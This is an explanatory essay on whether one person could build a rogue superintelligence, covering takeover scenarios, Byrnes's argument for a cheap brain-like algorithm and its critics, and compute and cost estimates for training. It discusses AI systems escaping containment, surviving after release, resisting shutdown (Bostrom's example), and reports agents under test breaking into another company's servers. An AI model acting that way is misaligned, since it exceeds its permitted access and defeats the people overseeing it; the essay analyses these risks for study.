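# Could One Person Build a Rogue Superintelligence? The Dispute and the Proposed Barriers

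## The scenario and what is disputed about it

The lone-actor scenario is a hypothetical AI catastrophe started by one person, or a very small group, without the backing of a large company or a state. The lone actor builds a superintelligent AI system in private, or modifies somebody else's, and then loses control of it or releases it on purpose. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives nearly the same definition. Nobody has yet publicly demonstrated such a system. People who write about AI risk disagree about whether anyone outside a large organisation could ever build one, and whether the law, identity checks, the price of chips and electricity, or better-equipped opponents would stop a person who tried.

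The scenario ends with a rogue system, meaning one that pursues harmful ends outside anyone's effective control, whether by accident or by its maker's design. "AI takeover" is a stronger term, since a rogue system may not succeed in those ends. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* reserves the term for a future in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions.

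"Plausible A.I. Takeoff Scenario Short Story", published in 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, presents the scenario in a very pure form. "Takeoff" is the field's word for the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The story's narrator is an AI running on an ordinary laptop in a residential part of Wellington, New Zealand. Its goal involves paperclips, an old stand-in for any goal of making as much as possible of one physical thing, and it moves from the laptop to better hardware.

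Readers immediately questioned the story's use of a laptop. One objected that the first such system would far more likely start on the best computer of a company like OpenAI, and worried that sceptics would see the laptop and dismiss the whole subject. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the story would be even less plausible if progress came from many small ideas, because slightly weaker systems would already have taken the easy opportunities. He added, however, that a single missing insight might be enough, and it could turn up anywhere. The story's author conceded that it was not a prediction, and that it assumed a large hardware overhang (far more computing power available than the software needs) and no safety measures, neither of which was especially likely. The author also offered a different scenario that is harder to dismiss, in which the AI was not the first of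 its kind and its programmer had taken a leaked algorithm from a large project, changed its goal and altered the safeguards.

### Where the picture comes from

Much of the reasoning behind the laptop scenario goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who began writing about smarter-than-human machines in the 1990s. *Reducing long-term catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2010) starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this the intelligence explosion. In *New report*, Yudkowsky later wrote that the idea depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which is roughly how much extra ability a system gains from each round of effort or computing power that goes into improving it. If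 the returns are high enough, a system that starts with modest abilities can become far more capable.

Two further premises completed the argument. The Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked, suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" and that progress would depend more on new insight than on faster chips. Yudkowsky also wrote on his own website that the goals of the first mind able to improve itself may determine the future of all intelligence that originates on Earth. These premises don't mention a person working alone, but if progress depends mainly on insight, each improvement helps produce the next, and the first system decides the outcome, then the builder's budget doesn't matter and a lucky amateur is as dangerous as a corporation.

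*Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* reports Yudkowsky's tongue-in-cheek "Moore's Law for Mad Science", which states that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Nobody has measured this rate, and there is no particular reason to think it would be steady. The serious claim is that technology keeps lowering the skill and resources needed to do great harm, so a small group may later be able to do what only a state can do now. Bostrom has since developed a related idea, the vulnerable world hypothesis.

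The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a superintelligence would most likely follow surprisingly soon after a human-level machine, and that almost any final goal would lead it to protect itself, improve itself and gather resources. A system whose only aim was to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might try to turn the Earth into computing hardware and would resist attempts to switch it off. This argument, too, applies no matter who builds the system.

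Later fiction has mostly stopped featuring a lone person working at home. Gwern (2022), in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, confined himself to known kinds of neural networks and known effects of scale, and his story starts with a researcher at a company. LessWrong's *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, a running list of such scenarios, includes an October 2025 entry on how the chief executive of an AI company could quietly take over the world. The closest real event so far also started at a company. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI gained access to the internet and broke into another company's servers. Lone actors still appear in the genre, though. The same list includes a May 2025 post in which Andrew Dickson calls it "untenable" that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 forecast, leave out open-source AI.

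### Three different builders

People who argue about the scenario often have different culprits in mind, and this causes a lot of talking past each other.

A malicious builder wants the harm. Such people do exist. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. But they are rare, and presumably very few of them could do original AI research.

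A careless builder intends no harm. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that few people would push a button they clearly knew would cause a global catastrophe. He was alarmed by people who are confident that the button does something else. Researchers might combine working algorithms without deeply understanding how the whole system works, then trust it to be friendly without a clear idea of what friendliness is or what would produce it. He thought this ignorance alone would not be deadly if the builders knew about it. The system would not have to hate anyone to be dangerous. The Singularity Institute argued that an indifferent machine would be a danger because it may have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive. Yudkowsky had once been close to this careless attitude himself. In 1996 he wrote that our sole responsibility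 was to produce something smarter than we are, and that any problems beyond that were not ours to solve. He now regards everything he produced up to 2002 as completely obsolete.

In a 2018 essay, the psychologist Steven Pinker granted that there might be deliberate bad actors, but argued that a culture of engineering safety would keep AI researchers from unleashing a malign superintelligence by mistake. That argument applies less to someone who works alone and answers to nobody than to a company with colleagues, reviewers and lawyers.

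A modifier changes a model that others have trained, a fallback that the Wellington story's author proposed. Modifiers may be malicious or careless. This case differs from the others in price, because someone else has already paid for the training, which is the most expensive part.

A barrier that stops one of these people may not stop another. A malicious builder will hide and ignore the law. A careless one has little reason to hide, may well comply with a rule they have heard of, and might stop if a knowledgeable person warned them. A modifier can avoid any rule that applies only to training very large models.

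### The steps in the chain

However the story starts, a lone actor who ends the world has to get through something like the following.

1. *An idea or a model.* One way in is a discovery that lets a little computing do what now takes a great deal. That would be a leap in algorithmic efficiency, which means how little computing it takes to reach a given level of ability, and which improves as methods improve. The other way in is a model that already exists: a stolen one, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone may download, run and modify.

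2. *Computing power.* Training creates a model from data; inference runs the finished model and needs far fewer chips at a time. The usual measure of training is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, added up over the whole run. For hardware it is the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, a common data-centre AI chip. Cost is the first barrier here. The legal one is the compute threshold, an amount of training computing above which a duty or a ban applies.

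3. *Staying unnoticed.* Chip sellers, cloud companies, electricity suppliers and the authorities all have some chance of seeing what is going on. Know-your-customer checks, an idea from banking, would make providers verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. A chip registry would be an official record of who owns each AI chip and where it is. A tripwire, a device that Bostrom discusses, is a sign fixed in advance whose appearance triggers a shutdown, an investigation or stronger safeguards.

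4. *Release.* The system gets out, either because its maker lets it out or because containment fails. Containment means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through narrow, supervised channels.

5. *Survival after release.* A program on the loose still needs chips to run on and electricity to feed them, probably money as well, while people are trying to find it and turn it off.

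6. *Overcoming opposition.* The system has to prevail against governments, companies and other AI systems, some of which may be about as able and run on vastly more hardware.

The three builders have different chances of completing these steps. A malicious builder can simply release the system. For a modifier, the second step requires only running a model, perhaps with a little extra training, rather than training one from scratch. A careless builder may take no precautions against discovery, and may also never contain the system properly because they see no need to.

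### Why both sides can sound right

Critics of the scenario point out that each step has a barrier, or at least a proposed one, and that the lone actor must get past them all. They add that such a person would arrive late. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The Narrative*, a response to Gwern's story, argues that in a world where a generic model can find new exploits and infect hardware, thousands of purpose-built models would have found the same tricks long before. Presumably defenders would have closed many of the holes by then. A reply to that post says it is an open question whether specialised models would get there first, and points out that GPT-2, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, outperformed specialised models on many language tasks.

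The opposing camp doubts the individual barriers. Yudkowsky told the science journalist Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he saw no law he could reasonably decree that would delay AI for very long on a planet where computers are already everywhere. The interview predates today's giant models, which need specialised chips that are easier to regulate than computers in general. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists to lower the barriers for rogue actors, though their claim concerns systems well short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky also thought it would be a mistake for better-equipped opponents to count on weapons to beat a superior mind, because weapons are themselves products of intelligence.

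An older disagreement underlies this dispute, about whether one project can pull far ahead of everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson doubted it, and Yudkowsky thought it likely. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange. A lone actor's system would face others of nearly equal capability if Hanson is right, but may face none if Yudkowsky is.

But both camps can also sound convincing for a purely arithmetical reason, because they tend to answer different questions. If the release is granted, and each of the other five steps independently succeeds one time in ten (an invented figure), one attempt succeeds once in 100,000. A critic who calls any particular story of this kind absurdly unlikely is correct. Good storytelling hides how unlikely it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that people often judge a detailed account more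 probable than a barer one, although every extra detail can only lower the odds.

Suppose 10,000 people try. If each of N independent attempts has probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 10% when p is 1 in 100,000 and N is 10,000. Someone who finds that risk intolerable is also correct, and does not contradict the critic.

The 10% figure shouldn't be read as an estimate, because it depends heavily on guesses that no one can check. The chance that at least one of the 10,000 succeeds rises to about 96% if each step works one time in five, and falls to about 0.3% if each works one time in twenty. No one knows how many people would make a serious attempt either; it could be 10,000 or none.

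It is also doubtful that the steps within one attempt are independent. Success at one step may make success at the others more likely. Suppose that one actor in a hundred is exceptionally able and passes each step half the time, while the rest do a little worse than one in ten, so that the average at every step is still one in ten. The chance of success per attempt is then about 1 in 3,100 instead of 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the exceptional actors. A system that helps its maker with the later steps would have a similar effect. Success at one step can also make another less likely, because the more chips someone gathers, the harder it is to stay unnoticed. If people who obtain enough computing power escape notice only one time in a hundred, the chance per attempt drops to one in a million, and the chance that at least one of the 10,000 attempts succeeds drops to about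 1%.

Attempts can also depend on each other, most importantly when they share an obstacle. For example, there may be no method cheap enough for one person to use. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such a method exists, in which case each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and that otherwise every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of at least one success among the 10,000 attempts is only about 1%, and a million more people trying would barely change it. In general, when attempts share an obstacle of this sort, the formula for independent attempts overstates the chance of at least one success.

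Attempts that build on each other are more worrying. Yudkowsky applies the same multiplication to biology. If an adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only 1 organism in 1,024 has all ten. Complex adaptations still evolve because selection can make one gene common before the next gene, which depends on it, starts to spread. Progress from failed AI projects could accumulate similarly if each project left behind code or a published model for the next person to start from. But a visible failure could just as well prompt a crackdown that makes every later attempt harder.

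Because the odds of each step multiply, halving the odds at any one step roughly halves the total, as long as the total is small. An imperfect barrier can therefore still be worth having, unless it stops only people who would have failed at the next step anyway.

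## Whether one person's discovery could be enough

Most of the barriers to a lone actor work only because training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computing. Someone who found a method that needed much less computing could ignore them. The Wellington story assumed such a method. In *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that one exists and that a small group will probably find it. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden jump to superintelligence. Byrnes acknowledges that he is in a small minority. He estimates that more than 95% of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

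### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes argues from the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He takes it to be a more or less uniform learning algorithm, with some 100 million repeating units, that starts out random and has to learn. The instructions for building a brain must fit into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet this one design let humans invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection to life on the African savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex works, though there are dozens of theories with toy simulations. Byrnes concludes that a much better learning method exists and has yet to be discovered. He calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and believes that language models don't have it and never will, however much computing power and engineering companies add.

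Byrnes also thinks the method would need very little computing. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could run a system as capable and as fast as a person, and could also train it from scratch. He compares the computing needed to a thousandth of what went into language models in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, probably trained mostly that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his figure comes to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. In practice he expects researchers to use about ten H100s. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at best, so ten of them would need 23 days at full speed, and perhaps two months at the speeds real training runs reach. One person could afford that. But Byrnes doesn't defend the guess in the post, and it rests largely on his own opinions about what the brain computes.

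Byrnes differs most from his colleagues on how much more research superintelligence would need once the new kind of AI does anything impressive. He expects zero to 30 person-years, while the *AI 2027* forecast has millions for the same stage. Byrnes reasons that a language model becomes useful early because it imitates human writing, while a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. By the time such a system could do useful intellectual work, it would already have nearly every part it needed, and its makers could enlarge it, speed it up and copy it. He expects this stage to last two years or less, and doesn't rule out that a single training run could complete it.

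After that, he thinks, tens of thousands of actors around the world would be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. Knowing where the giant data centres are would help governments only a little.

None of this requires recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky emphasized heavily. Byrnes thinks recursive self-improvement could happen but would only shorten the last stretch, because an AI that could do excellent AI research would already be good at everything else.

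Byrnes's argument supports the idea of a lone discoverer less than the image of the basement suggests. Thirty person-years of work would take ten people three years, but it would take one person most of a career. The count also leaves out the work before the first impressive result, which Byrnes expects to be most of the total. He expects researchers to do much of that earlier work in public, playing with toy models and posting their papers and code, which makes a lone actor much more likely to read about the decisive idea than to discover it.

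### Why nobody has found it yet

One reply is that somebody would surely have found a far better method by now if it existed, given how much money it would make. Byrnes associates this reply with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has argued with Yudkowsky about the speed of AI progress. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, but lists some exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which has long carried a million-dollar prize, and the decades of confusion about cause and effect before Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework for it.

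The Riemann hypothesis is a better comparison than suitcase wheels, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on luggage research. But it supports only the claim that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, and this one might stay hidden for another century. Byrnes usually says 5 to 25 years, and adds that nobody knows. His best answer is the cortex, since brains exist and no one can build one. That proves that some method works, but not that it needs little compute on ordinary chips or that anyone is close to finding it.

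Some readers doubt that anything important is missing. A commenter on the post cited the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already worked out much of how the cortex works. The commenter added that several newer network designs perform only about as well as the transformer, the design behind current language models, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. The similar performance could also mean that all these designs have the same defect.

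### One insight or many

How much a single discovery can do depends on what intelligence consists of, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this. Hanson held that ability comes from a great many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which different people improve a little at a time and then copy or buy from each other, so no one project gets far ahead. Yudkowsky answered by pointing to human evolution. Our brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzees' and have a similar design, but we can do vastly more.

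Christiano and Yudkowsky, who debated in writing in 2021, disagree more about timing. Christiano expects that before any AI can transform the world, a somewhat worse one will have transformed it somewhat. In one version of this prediction, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A superintelligence built in a basement would arrive without this gradual change as a warning, and Christiano has called the idea of a small group suddenly taking over the world "improbable and crazy".

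Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, put a similar objection to Byrnes directly. He argued that before anyone has the complete method, someone will have a weak and inefficient version of it, which will first be worth using on a huge cluster of chips, perhaps in combination with language models. He therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone with far more hardware will have automated large parts of AI research. He also pointed out that although a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, developing today's models still took years.

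Byrnes had already argued in his post that a gradual rise needs a bottleneck, some missing ingredient without which a system can do impressive things but stays short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He couldn't see what that ingredient would be. Greenblatt suggested efficiency, since early versions might need a thousand times more computing than a brain does to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a while. Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of innovations, because evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful. If there are 20 innovations, a system with only some of them might be a general intelligence that is very expensive to run, or no better than an unskilled person, and the rest could each take a lot of work to find. Byrnes's answer to the argument from evolution was that a half-finished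 system wouldn't do anything that language models can't do already, so it wouldn't count as impressive.

That answer is consistent, but it implies a harder task for a lone actor, because the more pieces someone needs before seeing any payoff, the less likely one person is to assemble them all. The exception is the case Byrnes raised under the Wellington story, in which only one insight is missing. One of his readers compared it to copying a modern steam engine part by part, where the copy may not run at all until the last part is in place. If other people have already published nineteen of the twenty pieces, almost anyone could supply the twentieth.

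One commenter on the Wellington story guessed that such a scenario had less than a 5% chance of happening, but no one has a good way to check the guess.

The history of language models is a partial test of who is right about small improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In their small-scale experiments, the main innovations together accounted for less than a factor of 10. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10. That leaves a factor of at least 220 to explain. According to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the gain came from innovations that improve efficiency more as the amount of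 computing grows.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, names two large improvements. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. He credits all the other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 with a factor of perhaps 10 in total. He thinks this suggests that when people try to do something in machine learning, they quickly get close to the best possible efficiency, and that the large jumps come from switching to a different approach. He calls the evidence weak and says he has no experience training language models. A commenter on the post objected that he should have counted newer training methods, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, because they let a small model match a much larger one trained without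 them.

On this evidence, Yudkowsky was right that a few ideas can account for most of the progress. The same evidence is much less encouraging for a person with one chip, because those ideas gave the largest gains to whoever had the most chips.

### Whether a large laboratory would get there first

A small team can have a big idea. The eight researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 trained the largest model in their paper on eight chips in three and a half days. But most of them worked at Google, and the idea's full value became clear only when companies scaled it up. The 2022 correction would have been nearly impossible for an outsider to find, because that meant comparing a series of massive training runs. Byrnes suggests that it also didn't make a big difference until training runs became huge.

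DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips, used 2.8 million chip-hours in the final training run of its V3 model, against 30.8 million for a comparable model from Meta. This is sometimes cited as proof that cleverness can replace hardware, but the run would still have taken 318 years on a single chip. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* also notes that the most effective of DeepSeek's innovations work best at scale.

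Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this pattern as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress would fail without limits on computing. For language models, then, a chip shortage would slow both the search for better methods and their use.

Byrnes expects that if his method needs very little computing, small experiments will be enough to develop it, and a large laboratory will lose its main advantage. He also expects the right approach to look like a minor research area until very late. It might have some enthusiasts and a few niche uses, as probabilistic programming does today, while everyone else works on language models. Its developers wouldn't need investors to pay for chips, so they would have little reason to launch a product, and superintelligence might arrive while they were still testing.

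One person's discovery could be enough, but the large laboratories would have to overlook something that Byrnes himself expects to develop in the open. Any company can read the same papers, and it can try a hundred variants at once while an individual tries one. The individual would need to make the discovery early and keep it secret, or the company would need to be cautious. Such caution is quite plausible, because a company might well stop to test a strange new system that an impatient amateur would simply run.

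### Physical limits and diminishing returns

Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in neuroscience and graphics chips, thinks a method that needs so little compute probably doesn't exist. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell (2023) argues that evolution has explored designs for intelligence over hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly found similar solutions in separate lineages, and that researchers have since rediscovered those solutions as neural networks. A radically better design that also runs on current chips would have to be in an isolated part of the design space that both evolution and researchers have missed. He estimates that training a human-level system takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's figure.

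Cannell also uses physics to dispute Yudkowsky's claim that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. *Brain Efficiency* starts from the same limit, the Landauer limit, which is the least energy an ordinary computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, or about 0.018 electronvolts at room temperature. The brain performs perhaps 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or about 600,000 electronvolts per operation. But a synaptic operation is more like a multiplication than the erasure of a single bit. Cannell estimates that a fairly precise one needs some 100,000 charge carriers at 0.1 electronvolts each, or 10,000 electronvolts in total, and signals along the brain's wiring need additional energy. On those figures, the brain's efficiency could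 improve by a factor of 60 at most. If the brain is that close to the limit, a machine that matches it will have used up most of the possible gains in hardware, and a sudden leap beyond it becomes much harder.

Parts of this argument did badly under scrutiny. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 rebuttal by a LessWrong user called DaemonicSigil, disputed the energy analysis. A prize contest on Cannell's claims then drew more than 100 detailed comments. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces one winner's calculation that an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable loses nearly 200 times less heat per bit per millimetre than the theoretical minimum Cannell had claimed. The organiser was very sympathetic to Cannell at first but became much more sceptical, and judged Cannell's model of wires "likely invalid". He still thought many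 of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible.

The energy argument might not matter much even if it is correct. Commenters on Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) pointed out that a machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull and could be the size of a factory. A commenter on the contest results replied that efficiency limits might still keep individuals from reliably building AI, even if they didn't stop companies. It is right to distinguish individuals from companies, but electricity probably isn't what would stop an individual. A machine that drew a thousand times the brain's 10 watts would cost about a dollar an hour to power at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

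Memory is a more serious problem. Cannell estimates that one high-end chip from 2021 can do arithmetic about as fast as a brain but has less than a thousandth of the memory that a brain-sized network needs. Storing such a network would take about 1,000 chips. Byrnes's estimate of a single gaming chip is plausible only if the useful part of a brain can be stored in far less memory.

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in 2014 that making a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. Suppose, for illustration, that the work needed to reach a level of ability grows with the square of that level, and that an AI works at a speed proportional to its ability. Going from level 1 to level 2 then takes 4 units of work at speed 1, or 4 units of time. Going from 2 to 4 takes 16 units of work at speed 2, or 8 units of time, and the next doubling takes 16. Each doubling takes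 longer than the last, so there is no intelligence explosion. If the work grew more slowly than the ability, each doubling would be quicker than the one before.

Naam's point mainly counts against recursive self-improvement, which Byrnes doesn't rely on. Byrnes expects the later gains to come mostly from bigger networks, higher speed and more copies. Those need chips, and Greenblatt's figures from Go give some idea of how many. He estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human. If Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP is enough to reach a skilled human's level and the method gets no more efficient, the same improvement would take 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. At the price one commenter on the post gave, about $200,000 for 3 × 10^23 FLOP, that would cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which a rich individual could pay. But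 Greenblatt expects much smaller returns than in Go once AI systems match top humans. On his estimate, the improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more computing and cost about $500 million, which no lone actor has.

### Evidence for and against, and the record of 2026

Byrnes's view would gain support if a small system that wasn't a language model learned a difficult new skill from scratch on a few chips, especially if it could do things that language models couldn't. A theory of the cortex that worked in more than toy simulations would be even stronger evidence. The opposing view would gain support if new methods kept appearing first on large clusters, as additions to language models, and if their benefits came in stages.

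The absence of such a system so far proves little. Cannell is right that every year without a sudden takeoff counts against the possibility, but each year is only weak evidence. If the discovery had a 5% chance of happening each year, any given year would still have a 95% chance of passing without it. Byrnes also expects the method to look unimpressive until two years or less before superintelligence, so his theory, like his critics' theories, predicts no sign of it yet. This makes his theory hard to refute and is also a reason not to put great confidence in it.

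His premise about language models is easier to test. In 2025 he wrote that they would never be able to carry out a project like founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, and that we would probably find out quite soon. No language model is publicly known to have done this. He also expected language models to remain a mundane aid to researchers, like a programming editor or a search engine. That prediction looks doubtful, because as of 2026 AI companies report that agents built on language models do part of their research. His broader prediction, that language models will never reach superintelligence, remains open. He hasn't abandoned his argument for a sudden takeoff, which he defended in a note added to the post in July 2026.

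Byrnes says he isn't sure he would care if language models found the new method themselves, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. It would matter a good deal for a lone actor, though, because the first superintelligence would then probably belong to a large company, and an individual who built one later would do so in a world that already had them.

Such a person could also skip the discovery and wait for ordinary progress to make existing abilities cheap. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the reduction might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. At that pace, costs would fall a thousandfold in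 about seven and a half years.

The computing needed to match an existing model may fall faster than that. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), estimates that it will fall by a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. A thousandfold drop would take a little over two years at a steady factor of 20 per year, and ten years at a factor of 2. A commenter objected that the estimate depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used far more computing than they needed to, so later developers could match them with much less.

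## The chips, money and power that training takes

A lone actor who doesn't discover a radically cheaper method has to use the same methods as everyone else, and those need a great deal of computing. A standard rule gives the approximate amount:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each about three-quarters of an English word. The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds 4. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only that fraction counts.

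The total computing needed for training rises faster than the size of the model, because a larger model also needs more text. The balance between model size and data, as corrected in 2022, is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 trillion tokens and about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a model ten times larger needs a hundred times as much computing.

### What a leading model takes

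Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Companies often don't disclose these numbers, so larger runs may well have happened since.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost about $490 million. To finish in 100 days, xAI would have needed about 100,000 chips working together and about 130 megawatts of power. xAI's public statements about its training runs are vague, so the true figures could be quite different.

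Electricity is the smaller part of the cost. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, 310 gigawatt-hours costs between $25 million and $62 million. A large company can get power quickly if it is willing to pay. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky). An individual could hardly do that unnoticed, which is one reason regulators like to focus on computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes computing as detectable, because large training runs draw so much power; excludable, because governments can restrict who gets advanced chips; and quantifiable, because anyone can count operations.

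The final training run is a small part of what a company spends to develop a new model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with 9.6% going to final runs for the models it released. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. If xAI's share was in the same range, the computing behind Grok 4 cost between $2 billion and $5 billion altogether.

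A latecomer might skip some experiments by learning from others what works, but the evidence for this is thin. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea, while Z.ai's share doesn't. Even MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year.

Anyone can download trillions of tokens of ordinary text for free, but the specially prepared answers and practice tasks that companies use in the later stages of training are expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI, and one supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. Staff are also expensive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year.

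Training's need for chips, money and power is growing fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of that money presumably pays for serving customers, which a lone actor wouldn't have to do.

### One person with eight chips

Suppose that a lone actor has eight H100s, which is what a standard server holds. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the total for the year is

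8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^23 FLOP.

Renting the eight chips for a year costs about $130,000 to $155,000 at the $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour that Epoch AI used for Grok 4. A lone actor who owned the chips would have to supply around 10 kilowatts to run them, including networking and cooling. That is as much electricity as eight or nine average American homes use, and far less than a data centre uses.

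With 10^23 FLOP, one person could train a model with about 29 billion parameters on 580 billion tokens. OpenAI used roughly three times as much computing to train GPT-3, its leading model in 2020. The eight chips would take a year to provide 10^23 FLOP and 5,000 years to repeat the training run for Grok 4.

The 40% figure may be too high. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for most training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At those rates the gap is roughly 6,000 to 13,000. However, if xAI did get 5 × 10^26 FLOP out of 246 million chip-hours, its chips ran at about 56% of their peak speed, and a lone actor who matched that would face a gap of only 3,500. If efficiency triples annually, even the larger correction changes the waiting time by less than a year.

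### How long better methods would take to close the gap

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of r every year, a 5,000-fold gap closes in ln 5,000 / ln r years. Estimates of r vary widely. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues found a factor of about 3 in a 2024 paper and about 6 in a 2025 one. Ho's own best guess is now around 10, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's estimate of 60 is the highest well-known figure.

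| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Years to gain a factor of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 7.8 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 4.8 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess, Epoch AI | 3.7 |
| 20× | Overall expectation for the next year, MIRI | 2.8 |
| 60× | Weighted average for 2023 to 2025, MIRI | 2.1 |

Counting from Grok 4's release, eight chips would be enough by 2033 at 3× a year, by 2030 at 6×, and by August 2027 at 60×. Training would then take another year.

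The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho's 2024 paper covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from ordinary text. MIRI's analysis covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stage that makes a model better at reasoning and following instructions. The 2025 paper mostly reflects gains from pre-training, plus some from post-training.

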